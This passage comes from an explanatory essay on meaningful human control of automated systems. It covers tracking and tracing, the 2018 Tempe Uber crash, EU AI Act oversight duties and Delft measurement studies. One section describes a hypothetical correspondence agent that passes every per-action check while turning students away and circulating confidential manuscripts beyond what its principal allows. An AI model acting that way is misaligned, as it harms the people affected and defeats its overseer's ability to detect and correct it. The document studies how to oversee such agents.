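A system has to track both facts and reasons. If there are children at a target, a weapon system must register them, and if their presence changes what the commander has reason to do, the system's behaviour must change as well. The 2018 wording requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and someone must be able to demonstrate and verify this, however many layers of software and devices separate a person from the final effects. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on properties that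 AI developers can design for, applies the condition to the "human-AI system" and compares tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer moves with the temperature of the room.

The tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, so engineers can sometimes satisfy it without improving the machine. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives it a separate lane.

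### Proximal and distal reasons

The definition requires only that the reasons be human, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit. They conclude that a system can be under meaningful human control while ignoring its operator, provided that it sufficiently tracks the reasons of a designer, a programmer or a legislator. They also conclude that a system can pursue bad ends while under meaningful human control.

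Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's wish to brake, are simple and close in time to the action, while distal reasons are more general and further from it. Veluwenkamp quotes their example of a car that steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and so do well at work the next day. Reasons such as society's interest in safety lie beyond the driver's own plans and reach the car through laws and road signs. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides the range into moral reasons (respecting regulations), strategic ones (going home), tactical ones (overtaking) and operational ones (steering).

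A car's design determines which of these reasons affect its behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* points out that one automated car may respond mainly to its driver and another to people further up the chain. An old car with no automation responds almost perfectly to proximal reasons, since it turns when the driver turns the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this is not enough for a partly automated car. The driver in the 2016 crash had chosen to let the car steer, and he also wanted to arrive safely. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, but it could not detect that his two aims conflicted, and it did not slow down and pull over when he failed to respond to its warnings. Better automation might therefore have given him more control over his journey, which is a problem for any regulator who assumes that control increases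 with the amount of driving a person does.

### One car, three people

The scale sorts reasons but does not determine which should take priority. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but delays traffic.

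Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and a parked van hides the kerb. The driver is late and wants to go fast. The maker wants a comfortable ride, so it wants the car to brake no harder than 2 metres per second squared. The legislator wants to protect pedestrians, which here means that the car must be able to stop if someone steps out 15 metres ahead. The car reacts in half a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared in an emergency. At a speed of *v* metres per second and a braking rate of *a*, it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. From 50 km/h, it needs 19 metres with emergency braking and 55 metres with gentle braking.

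| Whose reasons the car tracks | What it does at the crossing | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's (speed) | Holds 50 km/h, and cannot stop within 15 metres | The driver is no longer in a hurry |
| The maker's (comfort) | Keeps a steady speed and never brakes hard, even for a pedestrian | The maker decides that passengers can put up with harder braking |
| The legislator's (protecting pedestrians) | Approaches at 43 km/h or less, and brakes as hard as it has to | The van drives off and the kerb is visible |

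All three cars track somebody's reasons. Real makers care about more than comfort, and most drivers care about pedestrians, but an inspector still cannot say whether a car "tracks human reasons" until someone has decided whose reasons count.

Even when the legislator's reasons come first, the car's speed depends on whose reasons come second. It approaches at 43 km/h if the driver's hurry is second, but at about 24 km/h if the maker's concern for comfort is, because it must then be able to stop within 15 metres by gentle braking alone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule for such conflicts, under which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, a car that follows this rule passes a wreck at night, takes the controls away from a tired driver who wants to go home, and makes him stop to help.

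The rule gives an odd result at the crossing. A maker's comfort policy, set years ago for every journey, is arguably more distal than one driver's hurry this morning. The rule would then require 24 km/h, and the company's policy would override the driver's hurry only because the company decided earlier and more generally. Distance from the action is therefore a poor guide to a reason's importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on the rule. They accept that other policies might give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

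Consulting experts produces a longer list of reasons but only a partial ranking. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles and sorted their answers into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, comfort, fairness and environmental responsibility. They linked these to the people concerned, such as lawmakers, designers, occupants and other road users. The specialists consistently put safety first, although one remarked that a car that prioritized zero risk might never move. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, so the reasons listed for lawmakers or cyclists are those the specialists think these groups have.

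The experts treated legal compliance as more negotiable. The interviewers showed them a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which was empty. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clear majority would have the car overtake, and uses the same case to test whether a list of human reasons changes an AI model's driving decisions. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had written in 2018 that a self-driving car must always comply with *all* the traffic rules that public authorities set, which would keep the car behind the cyclist. A regulator could hardly approve a car that breaks the law, even where most experts would want it to, so lawmakers would probably have to write the exception into the traffic code first.

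### What moves people and what ought to move them

At the crossing, the driver's "reason" was what the driver wanted. Veluwenkamp points out that the word has another meaning, which writers on tracking have mostly overlooked. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on a standard account is a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds of reason occur all along the scale from proximal to distal, since a driver can be wrong about which exit to take (proximal) or about what will help their career (distal).

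Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict who acts on an irresistible craving still responds to motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug and a belief about how to satisfy it. But the addict cannot act on the fact that stopping would lead to a better life. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, people under hypnosis would have it too.

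An inspector would look for different things under the two readings. Suppose the driver at the crossing wrongly believes that nobody is behind the van and presses the accelerator.

- On the motivating reading, the inspector finds out what the driver wants, from the pedals, the settings and perhaps an interview. The test is whether the car's behaviour changes when those wishes change. A car that speeds up towards a child because its driver pressed the pedal passes.
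- On the normative reading, the inspector leaves the driver's wishes alone and changes the facts, for instance by putting a dummy behind the van and then taking it away. A car that brakes against the driver's command passes.

The normative test is closer to what most people would want from a car. It is also easier to run, because an inspector can put a dummy in the road more easily than change someone's mind. But somebody must first decide which facts count as reasons for which actions, and the inspector can't find that out on a test track. In practice a regulator would have to take the list of reasons from the law. That brings back the problem of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines, where the law may forbid crossing the lines even when there is good reason to pass.

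Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are not entirely consistent about this. Their definition mentions "moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", which sounds normative. But they also discuss a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They conclude that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. That conclusion fits the motivating reading. On the normative reading, the weapon fails the condition because the reasons against the attack did not affect what it did. Two inspectors who agreed on all the facts of the attack could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they used different readings.

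The normative reading also has a drawback. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. The danger to a pedestrian is then a reason for the driver, the maker and the legislator alike, so the fact that a car tracks it does not show which of them controls the car. Yet supporters of the tracking condition have used it to identify who is in control, for instance by arguing that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions.

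Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to rejecting some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification, because theories of individual responsibility would no longer provide one. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to the tracing condition. He prefers the last option, and a regulator probably should too. The regulator could then decide which facts a system must respond to without first deciding whose reasons they are, and assign the duties separately.

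### AI agents that pass every single check

A car's failure to track usually shows up at a particular place, such as a crossing, but an AI agent's failures may not show up in any single action. The main example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* is an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Whenever it declines a meeting, it has a good local reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whom the researcher considers it a duty to supervise. If eight of ten declined requests came from students, anyone who checked just one of the ten would still find a proper justification. The agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts to people who each have a fair claim to see them, until confidential work has circulated far more widely than the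 researcher would allow.

In both cases proximal tracking succeeds and distal tracking fails. Approving every action would prevent this, but then the agent would save no time. Reviewing totals afterwards comes too late for the students. The paper proposes that the researcher write the distal reasons down beforehand in a "normative agenda", which contains:

- the purposes of the work, and which come first if they conflict;
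- the limits of what the agent may do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh where the rules do not settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person.

The researcher later inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns across many actions, and revises the agenda. The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. An inspector can test this by editing the written agenda and running the agent again in a test environment, which is much easier than changing what a driver wants.

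But the agenda contains only what the researcher thought of. In the example, nobody had written down that supervision matters more than routine meetings, and the researcher noticed the omission only because of the week's refusals. An inspector who compared the agent's log with the agenda would have found nothing wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* classes an incomplete agenda as a "specification failure" and relies on repeated inspection to improve it, but that comes too late for the students the agent has already turned away.

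In reply to Veluwenkamp, the paper also argues that the researcher owes students supervision as their supervisor and owes confidentiality as a member of an institution. Even if such reasons ultimately hold for everyone, they enter the agenda through this person's roles, so an agent that tracks them tracks the researcher's reasons in particular. The reply is plausible for one person who supervises one or more agents, and the paper limits its account of responsibility to such cases. It is harder to apply to the car at the crossing, where a driver, a maker and a legislator have different roles and want different things. One could also argue that the role alone identifies the researcher and that tracking adds little.

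The proposal is meant to fit existing law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability of overseers to detect "unexpected performance". For agents, the paper interprets this as detecting patterns across many actions rather than individual actions. It also warns that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", paperwork that satisfies a regulator while the researcher controls nothing of substance.

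### Tracking as a legal duty

A regulator could write an enforceable requirement for the hidden crossing. Where an obstacle hides the kerb, the maker must ensure that the car approaches at a speed from which it can stop within 15 metres. A type-approval authority would check this on a test track with a van and a dummy, and every run would have to succeed. This requirement answers all five questions that an enforceable requirement has to settle. But to write it, the regulator had to put the legislator's reasons first and replace "respond to reasons" with a distance. It also covers only one kind of crossing, so someone would have to repeat the exercise for cyclists, roadworks and everything else a car might meet.

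As a general duty, "the system must track the relevant human reasons" answers one of the five questions in part and leaves the other four open. Under the theory, one can observe tracking by changing a reason or a fact, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. Researchers have begun to turn this test into numerical measures.

The duty to meet the tracking condition does not fall on any particular party, because tracking is a property of the whole system of people, machines, roads and laws. If a car cannot handle cyclists, the fault may lie with its maker or with the authority that did not build a separate cycle lane. The duty's requirements depend on whose reasons take priority and on whether "reasons" means what people want or what they ought to want.

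Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone may have to set a reasonable threshold of responsiveness for each purpose. A percentage would not be enough, because of cases like Tony's. A car could respond correctly to 99.9% of trucks and still miss every white one against a bright sky, so the regulator would also have to specify the conditions in which no failure is acceptable.

The theory does not specify who should check a car for tracking, and this choice matters more than the choice of who enforces a speed limit. A police officer can enforce a limit without judging whether it is a good one, but someone who checks for tracking may have to decide whether a driver's lost time outweighs a cyclist's discomfort. It would be strange to leave that decision to an engineer at a test station.

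## The tracing condition: who must understand and answer for the system?

A car could respond correctly to every reason that matters even if nobody who built, sold or drove it understood how it worked. Such a car would meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition, so an inspector applying both would have to examine people as well as the car.

### Owning a way of deciding

Guidance control requires that a person's way of deciding be their own. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain, people make it their own by taking responsibility for it. They must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may resent them, or have other moral reactions to them, because of those effects. Someone who decides by tossing a coin meets these conditions, because they know nobody will accept the coin as an excuse. A victim of manipulation may also respond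 to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

In the version for machines, the way of deciding includes the machine, and its owner can be anyone involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must meet two requirements:

- **Understanding the system:** they understand, or are "in the position to understand", what the system can do and how its use may affect the world.
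- **Recognising their own responsibility:** they understand, or are in the position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

The name "tracing" comes from cases like the drunk driver's, in which responsibility for a crash traces back to the earlier choice to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. With complex machines, it often traces back through several people. Some aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision, and pilots normally leave such split-second manoeuvres to the computer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must therefore check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a later collision. But no pilot can inspect everything, so responsibility may trace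 back to a mechanic or a designer who failed earlier. Designers must also build systems that pilots can check without undue difficulty.

### Why one person must meet both requirements

Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though someone meets each requirement. The tracing condition is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards, so the same person must both understand the danger and feel responsible for acting on it.

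Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that ordering commanders to assess a weapon does not make them able to do it. They are replying to writers who think existing NATO targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control, because a commander who followed the procedures would use a weapon only where it behaves as intended. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says that before each deployment a general would have to compare the weapon's accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it could comply with IHL in that particular place. The general would also need to know whether the mission required closer supervision, whether the staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained.

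The definition is less strict than this discussion suggests. The programmers in the example are surely in the position to understand that others could blame them, even if they have never thought about it. They therefore meet both requirements as worded, and the weapon passes. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody in the example satisfies the condition, and that a commander who does not feel responsible may leave a weapon out of control however strict the legal duty is. The condition can thus be read leniently, to require only that someone could have understood, or more demandingly, to require that someone actually understands. A regulator would find the lenient reading easier to enforce, because training records and manuals can show what a person had the chance to learn.

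### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

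| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each switch discarded the history of her movement, so the software did not predict that she was crossing |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the driver |
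| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

**The safety driver** had completed three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummies simulating jaywalkers. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. She also had good reason to know that others would hold her responsible, since watching the road was her main task and Uber could fire drivers for using a phone. But she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

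**The engineers** knew more about the system's limits because they had designed them. Their software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its driving course prepared people for jaywalkers. They had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

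The engineers relied on the driver to handle emergencies, much like the programmers who leave the moral decisions to the commanders. But we cannot tell from a software design whether any particular engineer felt responsible for what the car might do. The engineers met both requirements on the lenient reading, but whether they met them on the demanding reading depends on what they thought.

In autumn 2017, Uber's managers made the system more dependent on the driver by replacing crews of two with a single driver, which allowed the company to run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had a camera facing each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, the videos showed 18 drivers breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had evidence that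 drivers, their main safeguard, could fail. The head of operations also served as safety manager, a title that implied responsibility, but had no experience in safety management and probably lacked the understanding the job required.

Arizona knew little about Uber's system because it had asked for little information. Its 2015 rules required only that someone inside or outside the car direct the car's movement if necessary, and companies did not have to apply for permission. On 1 March 2018, the governor began to require a written safety statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars carried a driver. The state therefore required less information about a system when a human was in the car.

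In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber as a corporation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

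The NTSB found that Vasquez was streaming a television show and looking towards her personal phone, but her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messages helped to distract her, and part of the responsibility traces back to whoever expected drivers to read them.

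On the lenient reading of the tracing condition, Vasquez was a suitable person to prosecute. She could understand the system and her own responsibility, and her inattention can be traced to her choice to look at a phone. But on this reading the car also met the tracing condition on the night of the crash, even though for several seconds neither she nor the software was doing anything to save Herzberg. The lenient reading concerns what people are able to know, and a driver who knows everything necessary can still fail to watch the road.

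On the demanding reading, it is less clear that anyone met the condition. The answer would depend partly on whether Vasquez knew that the car might suppress braking for a second without alerting her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to find out whether drivers are in practice "able and motivated" to do their part, and the investigators concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. A criminal court had to decide whether one defendant had broken the law, whereas the NTSB, which does not assign blame, could name Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and also list failures by Uber and Arizona as contributing factors.

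### Knowledge that is scattered or out of date

Herzberg's death depended on several conditions, and different people knew about different ones. The software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, and it discarded an object's path whenever the object's label changed. It also paused before braking, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was disabled, and the driver was alone with a phone. Each condition might seem tolerable to someone who assumed that another safeguard would work. The engineers could accept the pause because they assumed a driver would be watching, and a manager who did not know about the pause could more easily accept having only one driver.

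The tracing condition requires knowledge of what a system can do and what effects it may have, which need not include every line of code. A condition that required complete understanding would rule out nearly every machine, since nobody completely understands a modern car. At Uber, it might have been enough for one person with authority over testing to know that the car could fail to recognise a person crossing the road, that it would then not brake hard, and that only the driver could prevent a collision. A competent safety manager could have put these facts together in advance. Uber hired experienced people for such a job after the crash.

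Software updates cause a different problem, because they can make what a person has learned about a system out of date. By September 2018, Uber had a version that kept track of objects when their labels changed and accounted for the possibility that pedestrians would jaywalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The company also removed the one-second pause and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes made the car safer, but a driver who had learned the limits of the March version would have been wrong about the new one. An update could also remove an ability that drivers rely on. Machines that learn during use, as in Matthias's examples, may change without any update notice, so people may not realise that their knowledge is out of date.

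### Answering without being at fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* redefines the tracing condition in terms of a person's role. In its example, a research leader has an AI agent handle her correspondence. Her roles oblige her to protect her students' supervision and her colleagues' confidential work before anything goes wrong. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she must answer for it even if she took every reasonable precaution. The paper calls this "strict moral answerability".

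Answering, in this sense, means giving reasons to people with a right to demand them, such as the colleague whose manuscript leaked. The research leader may be able to justify what the agent did, or to excuse herself by showing that she could not have known about the risk. She might also show that the harm fell outside her role, or apologise. She can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

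The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. The paper adopts a reply by Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors. The research leader could not foresee this leak, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. As in the drunk driver's case, the reply depends on an earlier moment, but the driver did something wrong at that moment, while the research leader may have done everything right.

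The company that supplies the agent can also be answerable, for instance if its software fails to follow sound instructions. The paper argues that holding one person more responsible does not make another less so, and the research leader and the supplier may therefore each owe a full answer. In the Tempe case, this would let Herzberg's family demand explanations from Vasquez, the engineers and the managers without first deciding how much blame each deserved. But the paper excludes cases in which an institution such as Uber is in charge, and it does not settle who must pay compensation.

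Strict answerability helps victims because no one can refuse to respond by pleading ignorance. But this also means that a person can owe an answer for a system they never understood, so strict answerability does not guarantee understanding. The paper therefore also requires real oversight and says that people should not deploy an agent they cannot properly oversee. It says current agents are unlikely to meet its technical conditions for such oversight, and recommends postponing high-risk uses if they cannot.

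### Records, names and understanding

A law based on the tracing condition could require a record of events, a named responsible person, or a person who understands the system. Uber's testing shows how much these duties can differ.

| | What a law could require | How an inspector could check | What Uber had in Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The operator logs what the system detects and does, and keeps the logs | Read the logs | Detailed sensor data and video of the driver |
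| Named person | The operator registers who is responsible before using the system | Read the register | A driver in each car and a head of operations who was also safety manager |
| Understanding | Someone with authority over the system knows its limits and their own responsibility | Question that person | Trained drivers and expert engineers, but no clear sign that anyone had put the facts together |

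Records are the easiest to specify, and vehicle regulations already require data recorders in some cars. Records were very useful to the investigators in Tempe. But the camera had filmed Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break earlier in the same trip, on the same stretch of road, and nobody saw that footage until after she had killed someone. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. This makes the record useful before an accident, if the supervisor understands the risk and acts on the report.

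A duty to name someone is almost as simple, whether the law requires an individual or, as some laws do, a company. It settles whom a requirement binds and gives victims someone to seek redress from. It can also make other people less careful, as when Arizona required less of companies that put a driver in the car. If the named person has no power to change the software or stop the tests, naming them does little to prevent harm.

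The EU's AI Act goes further and explicitly requires understanding. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "properly understand" the systems' capacities and limitations, while Article 26 requires those who use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. These requirements are close to the first half of the tracing condition, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough. A certificate may not show that an overseer has enough, since Vasquez's training required her to pass both a written test and a driving test.

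An inspector would learn more by asking the person in charge about particular failures. What will the car do if someone crosses between junctions at night? If it does not brake, who will, and how does the company know that this person is watching? The NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive drivers, and have a group of experts evaluate it before allowing any tests. Pennsylvania had introduced a voluntary review of this kind in July 2018. All six companies that applied had to provide more documents or explanations before they received a permit. Such a review can establish what a company understands about its current software, but the state would have to ask again after any update that changes the answers.

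## Attempts to measure tracking and tracing

Two inspectors who question the same company about its failures may form different opinions of how well it understands its system, so a regulator would prefer something it can observe, count or score. Researchers have been trying to develop such measures for automated driving since about 2019, mostly in overlapping teams at Delft University of Technology, where the theory of tracking and tracing began.

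### Four properties to look for

In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have. The team, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, brainstormed about what would make a system meet the tracking and tracing conditions, then grouped their ideas. The properties are not experimental findings.

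One of their examples is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores their word choice, facial expressions and tone of voice. The software learned to score applicants from interviews with current staff, paired with their performance reviews. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists everyone who reaches it. Neither the applicants nor the employer learns how the software arrived at a score.

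| Property | What it requires | What an inspector could look for in the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Someone has defined the situations in which the system can and ought to operate, and the software stays within them | A document that names the jobs the software is for and the interests at stake, and a trial with a job that is not on the list |
| Compatible representations | People and software have matching pictures of the task, the relevant reasons and each other's limits | Whether recruiters who watch the same recordings mean the same thing by "teamwork" as the software measures |
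| Ability and authority that match responsibility | Nobody is responsible for more than they have the power to decide, or has the power to decide more than they are able to judge | Whether the manager has the time and information to overrule the list, and how often this happens |
| Explicit links between human and machine actions | People who make morally important decisions know that they are responsible for them, and others can trace an outcome back to those decisions | Whether someone can take one rejected applicant and find out who chose the training data and the passing score, and what they knew |

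The moral domain extends the operational design domain that carmakers specify, which is the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which an automated system is designed to work. It adds the question of where the system *ought* to work. A person can use a hammer to injure someone, for example, but ought to use it only to hit nails.

The requirement about responsibility is stated almost mathematically: responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, the driver may have final authority over the car but will lack the ability to use that authority. An inspector can spot a mismatch that large, but checking closer cases would require a common scale for responsibility, authority and ability. It is hard to imagine what unit that scale would use.

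*Meaningful human control* acknowledges that the property requiring links between human and machine actions goes further than the original tracing condition. The condition requires that a suitable person exist, and the property also requires a record that leads to that person, because otherwise nobody could check whether the condition holds.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider a system that completely lacks any of the four properties not to be under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave how much is enough to a close study of each case. They expect the boundaries of the moral domain to remain unclear because people disagree about morality. An inspector could therefore use the list to reject a hiring system that keeps no record of who set the passing score, but not to approve one that keeps such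 a record.

### A score for each person in the chain

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, and several colleagues have tried to quantify tracing. They start from the parts of an automated driving system, which *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (2019) sorts mainly into vehicle and driver components. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the next step, a "cascade" for scoring how far each person involved with the system can exercise meaningful control over it. Mecacci and other members of the Delft project report that engineers can apply the cascade to particular cases to find weak points in traceability.

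Scoring people separately is useful because the remedy depends on who scores badly. If drivers do, the maker can train them or redesign their task, but training drivers won't help if the designers score badly. Averaging the scores can hide a failure, because the same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition.

Suppose an assessor rates the weapon whose programmers leave the moral decisions to commanders who misjudge it. The programmers get 5 out of 5 for understanding and 1 for responsibility, and the commanders get the reverse. Everyone averages 3, which looks acceptable. To respect the tracing condition, the assessor should take each person's *lower* score and then the highest of these across all the people involved. If *u* is a person's understanding and *r* is their recognition of responsibility, the tracing score is the maximum of min(*u*, *r*) over all persons, which is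 1 for this weapon.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied both conditions to three crashes from 2016 and 2018. One was the Uber crash in Tempe, another was the Tesla that hit a truck in Florida, and in the third a Tesla ran into a parked police car in California. They treated the car and its driver as one system and answered in words:

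- **Tracking:** all three systems failed, because none braked or swerved adequately for something that any driver would want to avoid.
- **Tracing, recognising responsibility:** the drivers could fairly easily have known that others might hold them responsible.
- **Tracing, understanding the system:** it is highly doubtful that the drivers met this requirement, because people who only monitor a car lose track of the situation and react late.

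In Florida and Tempe, the automation had worked as designed. The analysis attributes the problem to a mismatch between the car's abilities and the job left to the driver. Someone who checked only for a malfunction would have missed this and blamed the driver.

The tracing result depends on what "understanding" includes. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in Tempe. Calvert and colleagues also count practical skill, meaning whether a driver can do what the system demands. Both answers may be correct, but a regulator who wanted a single score would have to choose one meaning.

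Starting from crashes also makes the tracking test rather easy to fail. If a car has hit a truck, we already know that it did not respond to the reason for avoiding the truck. We cannot tell from the crash how often the same car responded correctly on other days, or how a car that has never crashed would do.

### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, studied cars in everyday use. They drew on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. The interviews came from an earlier project, so the interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control. Most recruiting took place in Tesla groups on social media and focused on North America. The interviews averaged 78 minutes, and the team analysed 99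 of them, excluding four in German.

To measure tracking, the team chose four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and a system that keeps the car in its lane. A program searched the transcripts for related words that occurred close together, such as "emergency" and "braking". For each passage, the researchers then checked whether the feature behaved as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it. If both were true, they counted the feature as tracking both the maker's and the driver's expectations.

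Lane keeping and blind spot monitoring got two yeses in more than 80% of the passages about them. Results for the other two features were mixed. Drivers said emergency braking had prevented crashes, but also that it braked for obstacles that did not exist ("phantom braking") and failed to react to debris on the road. Some features made drivers uneasy even when they worked as described, for example when a car stayed in its lane but passed very close to parked vehicles.

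For tracing, the team took its criteria from Tesla's instructions to drivers and counted how many people mentioned each theme.

| What Tesla asks of drivers | What drivers mentioned (number of drivers) |
|---|---|
| Keep your hands on the wheel | Both hands on the wheel (39), one hand (13), it depends on the driving mode (16) |
| Stay alert | Watching the surroundings (17), highway driving (7), it depends on the driving mode (26) |
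| Be ready to take over | Control of the steering wheel (19), control of the pedals (10), it depends on the driving mode (28) |
| Accept responsibility | Agreed (19) |

These figures count mentions and are not rates. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, but the other 60 may have done so too. The study reports no effect sizes, and its richest evidence is in the quotations. Drivers tended to be more careful with FSD Beta, which they trusted less, and more relaxed with Autopilot on highways. One kept a hand on the wheel "just enough to satisfy the torquing requirement", the car's check for pressure on the wheel. Another accepted full responsibility and expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot.

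Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two Tesla systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. The interviews support this, with many cases in which a feature failed or a driver stopped paying attention. But both of the study's standards come largely from Tesla. The company's description defines what a feature should do, and its instructions make the driver the responsible person. If regulators adopted this method, a manufacturer could improve its tracking results by promising less. Tesla's manual already warns that bad weather and hidden lane markings can interfere with its systems, so an assessor could classify a failure in the rain either as a fault or as the car behaving as described. The study also tested only drivers for tracing, so it doesn't show whether an engineer or manager at Tesla would have met the condition.

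### Feeling safe and being in control

The interviews give mixed evidence on whether drivers' feelings are a good guide to whether a system is tracking their reasons. The 2025 study found no passage in which a feature failed and the driver still felt safe, which might suggest that they are, but an earlier paper on the same interviews suggests otherwise.

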